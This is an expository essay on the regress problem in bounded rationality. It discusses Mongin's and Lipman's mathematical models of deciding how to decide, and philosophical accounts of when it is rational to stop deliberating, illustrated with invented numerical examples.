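People often take an infinite regress as proof that a theory is false. In a famous example, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle used one in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) to attack what he called the intellectualist legend, the idea that an action is intelligent only because the person planned it intelligently beforehand. He pointed out that people can also plan well or badly: "if we are silly, our planning is silly, if shrewd, our planning is shrewd". By the theory's own logic, shrewd planning would need shrewd planning of its own, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that the theory was absurd.

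Mongin thought Ryle's objection would prove too much, because it would count against every existing theory of rational choice. All of them trace a good choice to some earlier process. The objection would apply to Simon's homeowner, who has to arrive at an acceptable price before judging any offers, as much as to an agent that maximizes expected utility.

Mongin's main reply was that a theory can involve an infinite series without being absurd. Game theorists, for example, often assume that the rules of a game are common knowledge, meaning that each player knows the rules, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on forever. No finite number of these statements captures the whole assumption, yet game theorists can also define common knowledge without mentioning infinity. If someone reads the rules aloud to two players at the same table, and each can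 see the other listening, that one event makes every statement in the series true.

Mongin also used the idea of a rationalizable strategy. A strategy is rationalizable if it is the best reply to something the opponent might do, which is in turn the best reply to something the first player might do, and so on. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, rock is the best reply to scissors, scissors to paper, and paper to rock. Players can repeat this reasoning indefinitely, but describing the loop takes only three moves.

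These examples show that a regress is not objectionable merely because it is infinite, but they do not fully answer Ryle. Common knowledge is a state that two people can be in without working through its levels one after another. Ryle was describing acts of planning, each of which would have to take place before the next could begin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* distinguishes cases in which a regress is itself the objection from cases in which it exposes some other fault in a theory. Ryle's argument is more convincing as the second kind. People do act intelligently, and they have no time for infinitely many acts of planning, so a theory that requires those acts must be wrong. A theory of decision avoids this fault if it allows some intelligent choices without prior planning.

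### Vicious and harmless regresses

Mongin proposed treating a regress as a mathematical series, harmless if the series converges and vicious if it diverges. The same theory can therefore lead to a harmless regress in one case and a vicious one in another, depending on the terms of the series.

Consider the cost of thinking, with figures invented for illustration. Suppose choosing an action costs $1 and each further level costs a tenth of the one below. Deciding how much to think then costs 10 cents, deciding how much to think about that costs 1 cent, and all the levels together cost

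1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + … = 1/(1 − 0.1) ≈ $1.11.

If each level costs nine tenths of the one below, the total is $10. If every level costs $1, the total is infinite.

It is unclear which of these cases is typical. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* suggests that the effort of solving each problem grows rapidly from one level to the next. If so, the total effort is infinite. Falling effort seems realistic for an agent with a ready-made rule, such as Horvitz and Breese's stopping formula, but much less realistic for one that has to work out each level for itself.

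Even if the total is finite, an agent may be unable to go through all the levels. Each level requires at least one mental or computational step, and if every step takes at least a billionth of a second, infinitely many steps take forever. Mongin suggested that an agent might get through them all if each stage took little enough time, and compared the case to the ancient paradoxes of motion. A walker who covers half the distance to a door, then half of what remains, and so on, still reaches the door. But the walker does not have to do anything separate for each part of the distance, as the agent does for each level of thinking.

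Mongin's own test is based on the decisions recommended at each level, not on the resources each level uses. In the test's simplest form, a regress converges if the recommended decision stays the same from some level onward. He also mentioned a looser version, in which the recommendations keep getting closer without becoming identical.

A regress can fail this test even when its costs are low. Suppose the firm's calculations give a price of $10 at the first level, $12 at the second, $10 at the third, and continue to alternate. Even if each level costs a tenth of the one below and the total stays near $1.11, the firm never gets a settled answer. Conversely, if every level costs $1 but gives the same price of $10, the regress passes Mongin's test, though a firm that insisted on checking every level would spend without limit.

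Conlisk saw no reason to expect that series such as P, F(P), F²(P) would often converge, or that the limit would describe any real decision maker if they did. Mongin proved that, under one simple assumption about costs, the recommendations usually never settle. Lipman proved that a related series always reaches a fixed point, where adding another level changes nothing.

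## Does the regress settle down? Two mathematical answers

Mongin asked whether a recommendation ever stops changing from one level to the next, and Lipman asked whether the list of things an agent could do, including all its ways of thinking, is ever complete.

### A firm that pays its programmers

Mongin's model simplifies one that he and Bernard Walliser published in 1988. A firm has to decide how much to produce, and the best output depends on the wage it pays. A rule assigns an output to every possible wage. If U(e, d) is the firm's profit when the wage is e and its output is d, the best rule r₁* picks the most profitable output at each wage:

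U(e, r₁*(e)) = max U(e, d), taken over all outputs d.

Someone has to work out what the rule prescribes. In Mongin's example the firm employs programmers to do this and pays them the same wage as its other workers. Let C₁(e, r₁) be the cost of programming the rule r₁ when the wage is e. At the second level, the firm looks for the rule r₁ that maximizes

U(e, r₁(e)) − C₁(e, r₁).

The answer can differ from one wage to another, so a second-level rule assigns a first-level rule to each wage, a third-level rule assigns a second-level rule to each wage, and so on. With only two wages and two outputs, the number of rules grows from 4 at the first level to 16 at the second, 256 at the third and 65,536 at the fourth. Each level has its own cost function.

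Suppose, using invented figures, that the wage is either $10 or $20 an hour and the firm can produce either 12 units or 8. At the low wage, the firm earns a profit of $100 from 12 units and $80 from 8. At the high wage, it earns $40 from 12 units and $50 from 8. A program that always gives the same output takes one hour to write, and one that varies output with the wage takes two. The table shows the firm's profit after paying the programmers.

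| Program | Net profit at $10 wage | Net profit at $20 wage |
|---|---|---|
| 12 units at the low wage, 8 at the high | $80 | $10 |
| 8 units at the low wage, 12 at the high | $60 | $0 |
| Always 12 units | $90 | $20 |
| Always 8 units | $70 | $30 |

The program in the first row is r₁*, the best first-level rule when programming is free. Once the firm counts programming costs, the program that always outputs 12 does better than r₁* at the low wage, and the one that always outputs 8 does better at the high wage.

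### Why the series does not settle

Mongin generalized this by assuming that, other things being equal, a rule uses more resources the more distinct outputs it has. The rules that use the fewest resources are then the constant ones, which give the same output in every state.

Suppose that r₁* is not constant, and take any wage. The constant rule that always gives the output r₁* prescribes at that wage earns the same profit and costs less, so it is the better choice at the second level. Because the output r₁* prescribes varies with the wage, the constant rule the firm chooses varies too, and so its second-level rule, r₂*, is not constant either. By the same reasoning, a constant second-level rule will replace r₂* at the third level, and so on forever. Mongin concluded that either r₁* is constant or the series never settles.

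*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* describes the exception as a case where the agent deliberates by a constant procedure, and adds that such procedures are typically irrational because they ignore evidence. In Mongin's model, however, r₁* is constant only if the same output is best at every wage, in which case the firm loses nothing by ignoring the wage.

The proof does not use the fact that, in the example, the wage affects the cost of programming at every level. Mongin thought the result might depend on this special feature, and wrote that the regress would change completely in character without it. But if one-output programs cost $10 and two-output programs cost $20 at either wage, the constant programs are still the best choice. The proof requires only that, at every level, the firm can make a different choice for each wage.

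### What changes from level to level

The firm in the table keeps the same output at every level, although its rules keep changing. Under r₁*, it produces 12 units at the low wage and 8 at the high wage. At the second level, it produces the same amounts using different programs. At the third level, it again produces 12 units at the low wage, because it follows the rule "whatever the wage, install the program that always outputs 12".

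How serious the result is therefore depends on what "decision" means in Mongin's test for a harmless regress. If it means the firm's output, the firm passes immediately, and the regress would not show in its production figures. The firm fails only if "decision" means the rule that produced the output.

The model also leaves out the cost of some work. At the low wage the firm saves $10 by installing the program that always says 12. But to choose that program, the firm has to know that 12 units is the most profitable output at that wage, which is what it hired the programmers to find out. The saving appears because the second level includes the cost of writing a program but not the cost of choosing one. The third level adds the cost of choosing the program, but not the cost of choosing the rule the firm used to choose it.

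A building manager could save money in the same way by replacing a thermostat-controlled heater with two simpler ones, one always on and one always off, and checking the temperature each morning to decide which to use. The simpler heaters would be cheaper only because the manager would be doing the thermostat's job. In Mongin's series, the job of responding to the wage likewise moves up one level each time, to a level where nobody has yet counted its cost.

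This makes the result less alarming than it first appears, but the problem is real. At every level, the calculation favors a rule that seems to need few resources because it leaves out some of the resources the rule needs. An engineer would make the same mistake by comparing programs only on the resources needed to run them, ignoring those needed to select the right program for each occasion.

### A condition that the proof leaves out

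The proof also requires all constant rules to use about the same amount of resources. Mongin did not state this condition, though he may have meant "other things being equal" to cover it. Without the condition, the series can settle even when r₁* is not constant.

Suppose the firm already has the program that always outputs 12 and can use it for free, while the other programs cost as much as before. Programs with two outputs still cost more than programs with one, as Mongin assumed. At the low wage, the firm uses the program it has and earns $100. At the high wage, it can earn $40 with that program or $30 with a new one that always outputs 8, so it uses the one it has again, and its second-level rule is now constant. If constant rules at higher levels all cost the same, every later level gives the same answer and the series settles.

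In this case the output does change. Under r₁* the firm would produce 8 units at the high wage, but it now produces 12, giving up $10 of profit to save $20 on programming. This is an optimally imperfect decision of the kind that Baumol and Quandt described. So a change in the firm's behavior doesn't always prevent the series from settling, and in Mongin's proof the series fails to settle even though the behavior stays the same.

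The output itself would keep changing forever only if the costs at successive levels kept favoring different outputs. For instance, arriving at 12 units might cost little at one level, while arriving at 8 might cost little at the next. The model allows such costs, but Mongin gave no reason to think they are common. If all constant rules cost the same above a certain level, the output settles at that level.

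The model covers only part of the regress. It includes the cost of calculation but not the cost of information, by which Mongin meant the resources an agent uses to formulate the problem. It also assumes that the firm optimizes at every level. A firm might instead discover at some level that it should stop optimizing and look for a satisfactory output, as Simon's homeowner looked for an acceptable price. Mongin thought that case was much harder to analyze.

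### Reflective coherence

Mongin used the model to question whether it is always rational to optimize. For this he introduced the idea of reflective coherence. An application of a principle is reflectively coherent if the principle gives the same answer whether the agent applies it only to the outside circumstances or also to its own use of the principle.

In the code-repair example, the program estimated that submitting its fix immediately was worth $7 and reasoning for another minute was worth $8.50, so under the principle of maximizing expected value it should have kept reasoning. If producing these estimates cost 10 cents, estimating first and then reasoning would be worth $8.40. That is still more than $7, so using the principle would be justified by its own standard. But if the estimates cost $2, the whole process would be worth only $6.50. The principle would then imply that the program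 should have submitted the fix without making any estimates, so this application of it would be reflectively incoherent.

Mongin compared reflective coherence to an ethical requirement not to pursue a goal by means that undermine it. A government that tried to create a tolerant society by killing all intolerant people would violate this requirement. He argued that if a principle of choice conflicts with its own use in some situation, there is good reason to abandon it there.

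Whether the firm is reflectively incoherent again depends on whether its answer is the output it chooses or the rule it uses to choose it. With the costs in the table, it chooses the same output at every level, but by different rules. When it already owns one of the programs, its output changes too once it counts the cost of programming. This second case supports Mongin's view better than his own proof does, because counting the cost of optimizing changes what the firm does.

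### Three replies on behalf of optimization

After discussing the regress with economists and philosophers, Mongin considered three ways they might defend optimization. One is to deny that reflective coherence matters. He answered that whether it matters depends on what they are trying to do. An economist who only wants to predict prices can use an optimizing model without asking whether optimizing is itself the optimal way to decide. But someone who claims that it is rational to optimize is making a claim about the principle, and can't refuse to examine how it applies to its own use.

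Defenders of optimization might accept that coherence matters but say that nobody can determine whether optimization is coherent, because people think through only a few levels and could not define the costs of higher ones. Mongin argued that this moves the problem from the agent to the economist. He also pointed out that it weakens the defense, because if optimization is rational only if it is coherent, and nobody can tell whether it is coherent, then nobody can tell whether it is rational. This is a good reply to anyone who is sure that optimizing is always rational, but it doesn't count against the weaker claim that optimizing often works well, since that claim can rest on results.

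Finally, defenders of optimization might say that every principle of choice leads to a regress, so optimization is no worse than the others. Mongin answered that this claim is probably false and, even if true, would not be a defense. For example, a firm could optimize up to some level and, at every higher level, keep the rule it had already reached. Its decisions and costs would then stop changing. He admitted that such a routine might be "grossly inefficient".

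That admission shows how little reflective coherence guarantees. A firm that always charges last year's price, and always chooses its pricing method by keeping last year's method, is coherent but may be losing money every day. The routine settles because the firm has decided not to look any further, and a bad rule would settle just as firmly as a good one. Coherence is therefore only a weak reason to adopt a principle, though incoherence may be a reason to distrust one in a particular case.

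Mongin called his case an argument, not an impossibility theorem. He thought it was effective if the burden of proof lies with those who believe optimizing is rational. In a 1984 paper, he had used the regress to support a weaker conclusion, that an agent can be rational without optimizing.

### A list that grows with each uncertainty

Lipman started with the actions available to an agent. In his example, the agent chooses between $100 for certain and $200 if a 500-digit number is not prime. At first, the agent has these two options and regards two states as possible, one in which the number is prime and one in which it is not.

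The agent could find out by computing. In Lipman's model, a computation is anything that gives the agent a result that depends on the state, such as a calculator that displays "prime" or "not prime". A procedure is a complete plan that begins with an action or a computation and specifies what the agent will do next for every result the computation might give. For example, "take the $100" is a procedure with no computations, while "test the number, then take the $100 if it is prime and the other payment if it is not" includes one computation.

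Adding these procedures to the list gives the agent something new to be unsure about, such as how long the test takes. Lipman therefore adds another set of states to represent that uncertainty, and then the procedures that could reduce it. The table shows how the list might grow.

| Level | New options | New uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Take the $100 or the other payment | Whether the number is prime |
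| 1 | Test the number first | How long the test takes |
| 2 | Read the calculator's manual before deciding whether to run the test | How long the manual takes to read, and whether it covers such large numbers |
| 3 | Ask a colleague whether the manual is any use | Whether the colleague knows, and how long the answer will take |

An option that appears at a higher level can change what the agent should do. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the number is not prime. Taking the uncertain payment is then worth 0.6 × $200, or $120. If the agent tests the number first, it will get $200 with probability 0.6 and $100 otherwise, which is worth $160 before costs. In the agent's view, the test is equally likely to cost $10 or $90 in lost time, so its expected cost is $50. Testing is therefore worth $110, and at level 1 the agent should take the uncertain payment without testing.

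At level 2 the agent can also read the manual to learn what the test costs, which takes $5 worth of time. If the test costs $10, the agent runs it and can expect $150. If it costs $90, the agent skips it and takes the uncertain payment, worth $120. The average is $135, or $130 after the cost of reading. Reading the manual is now the best first step, which nobody could have seen from the level 1 list.

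Let N(O) be the list that results from taking the options in a list O, representing everything the agent is unsure of about them, and adding every way the agent has of reducing that uncertainty. Starting with the original actions A, the regress is the series

A, N(A), N(N(A)), …

The series is complete if it reaches a fixed point, a list O for which N(O) = O. A fixed point is easy to get if the agent is perfectly rational, because it has no uncertainty of this kind, or if it has no way to compute, because there is nothing to add. Lipman wanted a fixed point for agents that are unsure of things and can think about them.

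### Why infinitely many levels may not be enough

Combining all the lists at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on might seem to leave nothing out. Every option in the combined list comes from some numbered level, and the next level, which is also included, represents the agent's uncertainty about that option.

Lipman showed that the combined list is usually missing something, because no level in the series lets the agent think about the series as a whole. For example, a plan might investigate a question from level 0, then one that first arises at level 1, then one from level 2, and so on without end. This plan is not on the list at any numbered level, because each of those lists contains only questions from lower levels, so it is not on the combined list either. But an agent that faced all the uncertainty in the combined list could follow the plan, so the list should include it.

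This plan never leads to an action, but Lipman allowed such plans on purpose. There is no general method for telling whether a computer program will ever stop, so it would be odd to assume that an agent can always tell whether a plan will. The same difficulty arises with plans that always end. Suppose the agent runs a computation whose result could be any whole number, then investigates a question that first arises at the level with that number (level 7 if the result is 7), and then acts. The agent performs only two computations, but the plan has to cover every possible result, so it refers to every level. A single computation that drew on infinitely many levels at once would also be missing from the combined list.

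### Continuing past infinity

Lipman's solution was to continue the series past the combined list. Mathematicians describe positions in an order with numbers called ordinals, which continue after all the whole numbers with ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. The combined list has position ω, and the list at ω + 1 includes the plans that the combined list left out. A series that continues in this way is called transfinite.

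The same difficulty returns at ω + ω, the position that comes after ω + 1, ω + 2, ω + 3 and so on. A plan can investigate a question from each of these positions in turn, and the list at ω + ω will not include that plan. To avoid this, the series has to reach a position so far along that no plan's questions can lead up to it.

A collection is countable if one can number its members as first, second, third and so on. Suppose that the results of computations are finite strings of symbols, such as words or numbers, and that each computation draws on at most countably many levels. A plan may then have infinitely many branches, but it still refers to only countably many levels. The ordinal ω₁ is the first that comes after every position with only countably many positions before it. For any countable collection of positions below ω₁, another position below ω₁ comes after all of them. Any plan available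 to the agent at ω₁ therefore refers only to levels below some earlier position, and the plan has already joined the list by that position. Nothing is left to add at ω₁, so the list there is a fixed point.

Lipman proved that this works in general. Agents whose computations have more possible results may need a longer series. But each branch of a plan contains finitely many computations before any given point, which limits how many branches the plan can have, and for any such limit, some ordinal is large enough.

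Lipman had to put one restriction on what counts as a computation. If every way of assigning results to states counted, there would always be more computations than states, and no list could be complete. He therefore limited how many sources of uncertainty a single computation can draw on. The limit can be a very large infinite number, so it excludes very little.

### When the ordinary series is enough

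The combined list at ω is already a fixed point if each computation has finitely many possible results and draws on finitely many levels, and each plan has a maximum number of steps. Together, these conditions prevent a plan from referring to infinitely many levels.

A computer with limited memory and a deadline meets all three. Lipman agreed that a maximum number of steps makes sense when an agent has to decide by a certain time and each computation takes at least some minimum time. He hesitated to assume a single maximum for all plans because many problems have no obvious deadline, and there is usually time for one more computation. But each plan only needs its own limit, however large. So the part of the theorem that goes beyond ω may not matter much for real machines.

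Even under these conditions, the list need not be complete at any numbered level. The table could continue through level 10 or level 1,000, with new questions at each. Lipman considered assuming that the agent's uncertainty runs out after some finite number of levels, which would end the series. He rejected this assumption as too strong because such uncertainty is what limits the agent's rationality.

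### What follows from Lipman's theorem

Lipman wanted to show that economists can consistently assume that an agent that can't find the best action can still find the best way to look for one. The fixed point gives them a model in which this assumption is harmless. The list contains every procedure the agent could use, including every way of choosing among procedures, and the model represents the agent's opinion of each. Lipman argued that an economist can then assume the agent takes the option it thinks is best, since there is no other reasonable way to predict its choice.

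The assumption is harmless partly because it is so weak. A 500-digit number picked at random has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being prime. An agent that knew this would normally take the uncertain payment immediately and expect almost $200. The agent that put the chance at 40 percent would spend time on the manual, and perhaps on the test, for almost no benefit. Both agents do what they think is best, and Lipman's theorem applies to both.

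The existence of a fixed point also doesn't mean that anyone can find it. Lipman proved that a suitable list exists but gave no method for constructing it. He also took the agent's opinions as given, though he considered where they come from an important and difficult question. For example, a player may have 45,000 possible strategies in a game, listed in order. The player will probably notice if the first strategy is always worse than the second, but may miss this and use the bad strategy if the second is moved to row 20,000. Both lists describe the same game, so an economist who knew only the rules could not predict which mistake the player would make.

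The theory places so few limits on the agent's opinions that it can fit almost any behavior. Lipman acknowledged that useful predictions require further assumptions. He added some in a separate paper that uses the model to explain why real contracts leave so much out.

A complete list does not remove the agent's uncertainty either, because, as Lipman noted, no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself. The agent can read the manual to find out how long the test takes, but it has to start reading without knowing how useful the manual will be. It could ask a colleague about the manual first, but it wouldn't know beforehand whether the answer would help. The complete list includes all these procedures, and the agent has to begin one without having fully checked it.

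### How both results can be true

Lipman learned of Mongin and Walliser's work only after finishing his paper, and said that their approach and conclusions were quite different from his. The results are compatible, because a list of options can be complete even if a series of recommendations never settles.

The firm whose calculations alternated between prices of $10 and $12 fails Mongin's test because its recommended price never settles. In Lipman's model, it can still choose a price. "Calculate once and charge the result" is one procedure, "calculate twice and charge the result" is another, and the complete list contains every procedure of this kind. The firm picks the one that looks best to it at the start. It might choose to calculate once, because each calculation takes a day, and charge $10. Further calculations would still alternate between the two prices, but the firm would not carry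 them out.

Each new answer in Mongin's series also replaces the previous one, whereas each new list in Lipman's keeps everything from the previous list and adds to it. Lipman therefore had to show only that the list eventually runs out of things to add. He also let the series continue past infinitely many levels, while Mongin required the answer to stop changing at some finite level. Mongin needed a specific assumption about costs. Lipman needed almost none, because the agent's opinion of each procedure already reflects what the agent expects it to cost.

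Both models leave out the effort of choosing among procedures. Lipman's agent has an opinion of every procedure before it has done any thinking, and it compares those opinions effortlessly. The list of procedures may be infinite, and *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* warns that such models need a proof that a rational choice from the list exists. Even if one exists, the agent has to recognize it. If comparing procedures takes effort, the agent could add "compare the procedures carefully first" to the list, but it would then have to accept or reject that option without careful comparison. Mongin's remark that no program automatically accounts for the resources it uses therefore remains true at the fixed point.

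## What could make it rational to stop

An agent that stops thinking always leaves some question about its thinking unanswered, such as whether it used the right method or thought for long enough. Economists and philosophers have proposed several accounts of how stopping can be rational anyway. They disagree mainly about what has to be rational: the action, the thinking that led to it, or the agent's general way of handling such decisions.

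### Knight's berry picker

The economist Frank Knight touched on the problem in a 1921 footnote about a boy who gathers and eats berries. In economic theory, the boy weighs the benefit of each further handful against the effort of picking it. A real boy hardly deliberates, and Knight defended this, writing that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation takes more effort than it is worth.

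This sounds like a contradiction, and Weatherson (2024), in *Ties*, considers two ways to resolve it. Perhaps everything the boy could do is irrational in some respect, and picking berries without much thought is the least irrational option. Or perhaps Knight used "irrational" only to mean "unlike the calculating agent of economic theory", and his point was that a habit of not calculating works best in the long run. Weatherson suspects that Knight meant something like the second.

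In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, the philosopher David Thorstad gives a modern example. A guest looking for a hotel near a conference decides to take the first room that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes continental breakfast. The guest passes up an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and later books a barely satisfactory one at the top of the price range. The method saves effort and may well be sensible, but in this case it leads to the worse room.

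### Stopping by convention

Conlisk advised economists to stop at F(P), the problem of how much effort to put into finding the best decision, and to ignore the rest of the series, at least at first. He thought P and F(P) were sensible questions about behavior but found F²(P) "overly convoluted".

Weatherson objects that a problem can be complicated to state and still have serious consequences. The later problems may also be harder than P, so it is unclear why a rational agent would stop after solving one of them. An economist who stops at F(P) would never find out, for example, that the code-repair program does better without its estimates if they cost $2.

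Conlisk also considered whether an agent could learn the best amount of effort without calculating it, by starting with some amount and adjusting it in light of the results. In Horvitz and Breese's formula, for example, the best run time is 9.16 seconds when k is 0.1 and c is 0.04. A program that wasn't given k or c could try 5, 10 and 15 seconds on many similar tasks. It would average net values of about 0.19, 0.23 and 0.18, so it would settle on 10 seconds and lose less than 1 percent of the best possible value.

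Conlisk called the conditions for this kind of learning "delicate". The agent has to face a series of problems that all remain complex enough for the resources used in deliberation to matter. The best amount of effort must be the same for each problem, because otherwise there is no fixed amount to learn. The agent must also find that amount. If a program had learned to run for 10 seconds, and its tasks then became harder and k fell to 0.03, it would do better not to think at all.

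Conlisk also listed circumstances that help people learn, including frequent practice, good feedback, a simple setting and little effort per attempt. Problems that stay complex seldom offer all of these. Milton Friedman and Savage had described an expert billiards player who plays as if he had mastered the laws of physics. Conlisk asked whether a young person making financial plans for a lifetime is more like that expert or like a beginner taking a first shot on a warped, moving table. The young person gets no practice, and therefore no feedback.

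Learning doesn't end the regress either, because the agent needs a rule for learning. The program had to try some set of run times on some number of tasks, and it could have checked whether a different experiment would have been better. Conlisk concluded that economists might have to defend the assumption of optimal effort as a "compromise of expedience". Expedience may justify leaving F²(P) out of an economist's model, but it doesn't give the firm in the model a reason to stop thinking.

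### Stopping when the result is good enough

In 1983 the social theorist Jon Elster argued that an agent should at some level decide to stop deliberating and act, and that it should do this by satisficing. To be sure it has the best option, an agent seems to need to check that more thinking would not turn up a better one. It can skip this check if it wants only an acceptable option, so the hotel guest can stop at the first room that meets the four criteria.

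Thorstad agrees that agents should make some decisions without higher-level deliberation, but replies that this is what Elster had to prove. Acting without further thought does not guarantee an acceptable result. Satisficing also requires the guest to decide how strict to make each criterion, in what order to look at the rooms, and when to relax the criteria if no room meets them. People often think about such choices, and then they have to decide how long to think about them.

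Elster could answer that the guest should satisfice about the criteria too, by accepting the first price limit that seems reasonable. That would stop the regress in practice, because a limit can seem reasonable without any calculation. But it relies on the guest's sense of what is reasonable, and a guest who is too easily satisfied will stop too early at every level.

Another objection is that "good enough" may be the wrong standard. The philosopher Michael Slote, who defended the view that an action is right if its results are good enough, imagined a homeowner who could get a higher price for a house with no extra delay or uncertainty, but declines because the lower price is satisfactory. Thorstad finds it hard to see how this could be rational, since the homeowner could at least give the extra money to charity. He suspects that Slote's verdict seems plausible only because people struggle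 to imagine a higher price with no drawbacks. Simon's homeowner is easier to defend, because refusing an offer of $15,000 means waiting for another that may never come. The wait and the risk justify stopping in that case, not the fact that the price is satisfactory.

Weatherson uses "satisficing" for any way of choosing that takes the effort of choosing into account. His example is a shopper who needs a can of chickpeas. The cans differ slightly in dents, label fading and ease of reach, so one almost certainly has a higher expected utility than the others. Finding that can would take more effort than it is worth, so the shopper may take any can within easy reach that is not obviously damaged. Weatherson acknowledges that the regress returns if one tries to define satisficing as making the best choice once all the effort of choosing is counted.

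### Judging an action by the thinking behind it

Simon suggested a different approach in 1976, when he wrote that behavior is procedurally rational "when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation". By this standard, the guest's booking is rational if taking the first acceptable room was an appropriate way to choose. Knight's paradox disappears, because neither the guest's thinking nor the booking was irrational.

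Some theorists have extended the idea to the regress. An action is rational if it results from rational deliberation, the deliberation is rational if it results from a rational choice of how to deliberate, and so on. This chain needs an end, and Lipman's fixed point or a series that passes Mongin's test could supply one. For example, the best option on Lipman's complete list would make everything that follows from it rational.

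Thorstad argues against this approach with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many highly intelligent people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. People seem to go wrong by reading "$1.00 more than the ball" as "$1.00", which leaves 10 cents for the ball.

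Thorstad thinks something irrational has happened, and asks at which level. Experiments suggest that people do notice they could be wrong, since they take longer over this puzzle than over versions with no tempting wrong answer, and feel less sure of their answers.

They may instead have been wrong to let the quick answer stand. But checking every quick answer would waste a great deal of effort. Suppose a person's quick answers are right 98 times out of 100, a mistake costs $1, and a careful check costs 10 cents. Checking all 100 answers would cost $10 and prevent $2 worth of mistakes, so the person does better never to check. Real people may be similarly good at judging when to check. When experimenters change the numbers in the puzzle, people tend not to make the mistake, which suggests that they let few bad answers through.

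If people manage their thinking rationally, and rationality passes down from each level to the one below, then 10 cents is a rational answer. Thorstad thinks this is wrong. It seems more accurate to say these people managed their thinking well but reasoned badly and formed an irrational belief. The same applies if they then bet money on it.

A rational person can be wrong through bad luck, but that is not a very convincing reply on Simon's behalf, because the person here had all the necessary information and could have checked the answer in seconds. A better reply is that Simon's definition mentions only the deliberation behind an action. If misreading the puzzle is not appropriate deliberation, then a bet on 10 cents is not procedurally rational, even if it was sensible not to check. Thorstad's example therefore counts mainly against the extended version of Simon's idea, in which rationality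 passes down through every level, but that is the version people have used to answer the regress.

### Judging each level separately

Thorstad proposes what he calls level separation. An action is rational if no other available action has a higher expected utility, and the same test applies separately to ways of deliberating and to metareasoning. The cost of thinking counts when we compare ways of thinking, but not when we compare actions.

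Suppose the hotel guest books a room worth $60 to them after passing up one worth $90. Taking the first acceptable room uses $5 worth of time and usually gets the guest a room worth about $60. Comparing every room uses $50 worth of time and usually gets them one worth about $90. The guest could also have spent $10 worth of time thinking about which method to use. The table applies level separation to these invented figures.

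| Level | What the guest did | Alternative | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Booked a room worth $60 | Book the room worth $90 | Irrational |
| Deliberation | Took the first acceptable room: $60 − $5 = $55 | Compare every room: $90 − $50 = $40 | Rational |
| Metareasoning | Used the first method without reviewing it: $55 | Review both methods, then use the better one: $55 − $10 = $45 | Rational |

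The guest acted irrationally after deliberating rationally. Thorstad thinks remarks like Knight's combine these two verdicts into one paradoxical statement. He thinks people are tempted to do this because they want to credit good thinking, which most theories of rationality overlook.

He also describes a mother who is so busy with work and bills that she gives little thought to a loan. She borrows too much, and her family loses its home. Thorstad considers the loan irrational, but not her decision to focus on more urgent problems. He argues that how well people think usually deserves at least as much emphasis as how well they act, for example when we ask whether she deserves help with housing.

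Under level separation, whether an agent is rational at one level doesn't depend on the level above, so there is no need to work through every level. We judge whether the guest deliberated rationally by comparing $55 with $40, and nothing in the row for metareasoning, or at any higher level, can change that result. The answers at different levels don't have to agree or converge either. Thorstad adds that real agents may face only the first few levels, because they can't act on higher-order considerations. If an agent did face a twelfth level, the rational choice there might be to do nothing, since such thinking could use too many resources and be too unreliable to be worthwhile.

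The verdict on the guest's action is harder to accept, because the guest could have recognized the better room only through deliberation that would have been irrational under the same theory. Thorstad accepts this, and points out that people who learn of such a mistake often take back their choice. But their reaction may show only that the other option was better, and their choice could still have been rational when they made it.

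Level separation also does little to help a guest decide whether to look at more rooms. The guest should use the method with the highest expected utility, but would have to estimate the figures in the table to identify it. That takes thought, and the guest would then have to decide how much thought to give the estimates.

### Whether the agent must know why stopping is rational

Lin observes that people make every decision in some way, so they can always ask which way to use, for example whether they have worked out enough alternatives. There is therefore always another question to ask, but showing that the agent has to answer it takes a further premise, such as that a decision is rational only if the agent first made a rational choice of how to make it. With that premise, no finite agent could decide rationally. Someone who rejects it can answer no to the question in the title of Holly Smith's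 *Deciding How to Decide: Is There a Regress Problem?*

A less demanding premise is that the agent must have access to whatever makes stopping rational, even if it never thinks about it. Philosophers call this position internalism. Externalists hold that stopping can be rational because of facts the agent is unaware of. Lin's paper also discusses this distinction and connects the regress with two broader theories of rationality: the Bayesian theory, in which an agent assigns probabilities to outcomes and maximizes expected utility, and the theory of adaptive rationality, in which simple rules can be rational if they suit the environment. Both need an account of stopping, since a Bayesian agent could always refine its probabilities further, and an agent with several simple rules has to use one of them.

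Internalism does not force an agent to think forever. A driver who stops deliberating after ten seconds may be able to explain, if asked, that more thought about two similar roads would not help. The driver had this reason all along and spent no time thinking about it. But one can ask what makes this a good reason. The internalist then has to argue that some reasons need no support, that reasons can support one another, or that an endless chain of reasons is harmless if nobody has to work through it.

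Weatherson's externalist answer is that an agent is rational if it follows the procedure that is in fact the best solution to F(P). The agent does not have to calculate that this procedure is best, or even follow it because it is best. Knight's boy can pick berries rationally without ever estimating their utility. The regress never starts, because the agent has no higher-order problem to solve before it can act rationally.

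Weatherson supports this by looking at agents as their designers would. Someone programming a machine with limited abilities would give it rules to follow and perhaps some knowledge of when those rules fail, but not necessarily the ability to follow them self-consciously. Russell and Subramanian similarly judge an agent by whether its program is the best its machine could run. Weatherson also argues that any finite agent must follow some rules without using another rule to work out how, a point he traces to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein.

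Weatherson imagines Martian economists to explain why the agent should solve F(P) and not some other problem in the series. In their models, every agent knows all the observable facts but has limited ability to calculate. Someone suggests that the models should also allow for missing information. The Martians object that an agent would then also lack information about this new problem, and would face a third problem that allowed for that, then a fourth, and so on without end.

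Most economists would reject this objection. They think an agent should do the best it can given its ignorance of the world, and they don't require it to investigate the full extent of that ignorance first. Weatherson argues that limits on calculation deserve the same treatment. The agent should do as well as it can within those limits, even if it can't work out what that involves.

One difficulty is that an agent can follow the best procedure by luck. Suppose two programs behave identically, each stopping after 9 seconds on a task where the best run time is 9.16 seconds. An engineer chose the first program's limit after many tests, while the second program's limit is a typing error for 90. Weatherson requires an agent's rules to match the best procedure "non-accidentally", which excludes the second program. So a rule's origin matters, but finding a good rule can use resources too. The engineer's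 tests might use almost no resources per decision if the program runs a million times, but they could use more than they are worth if it runs once.

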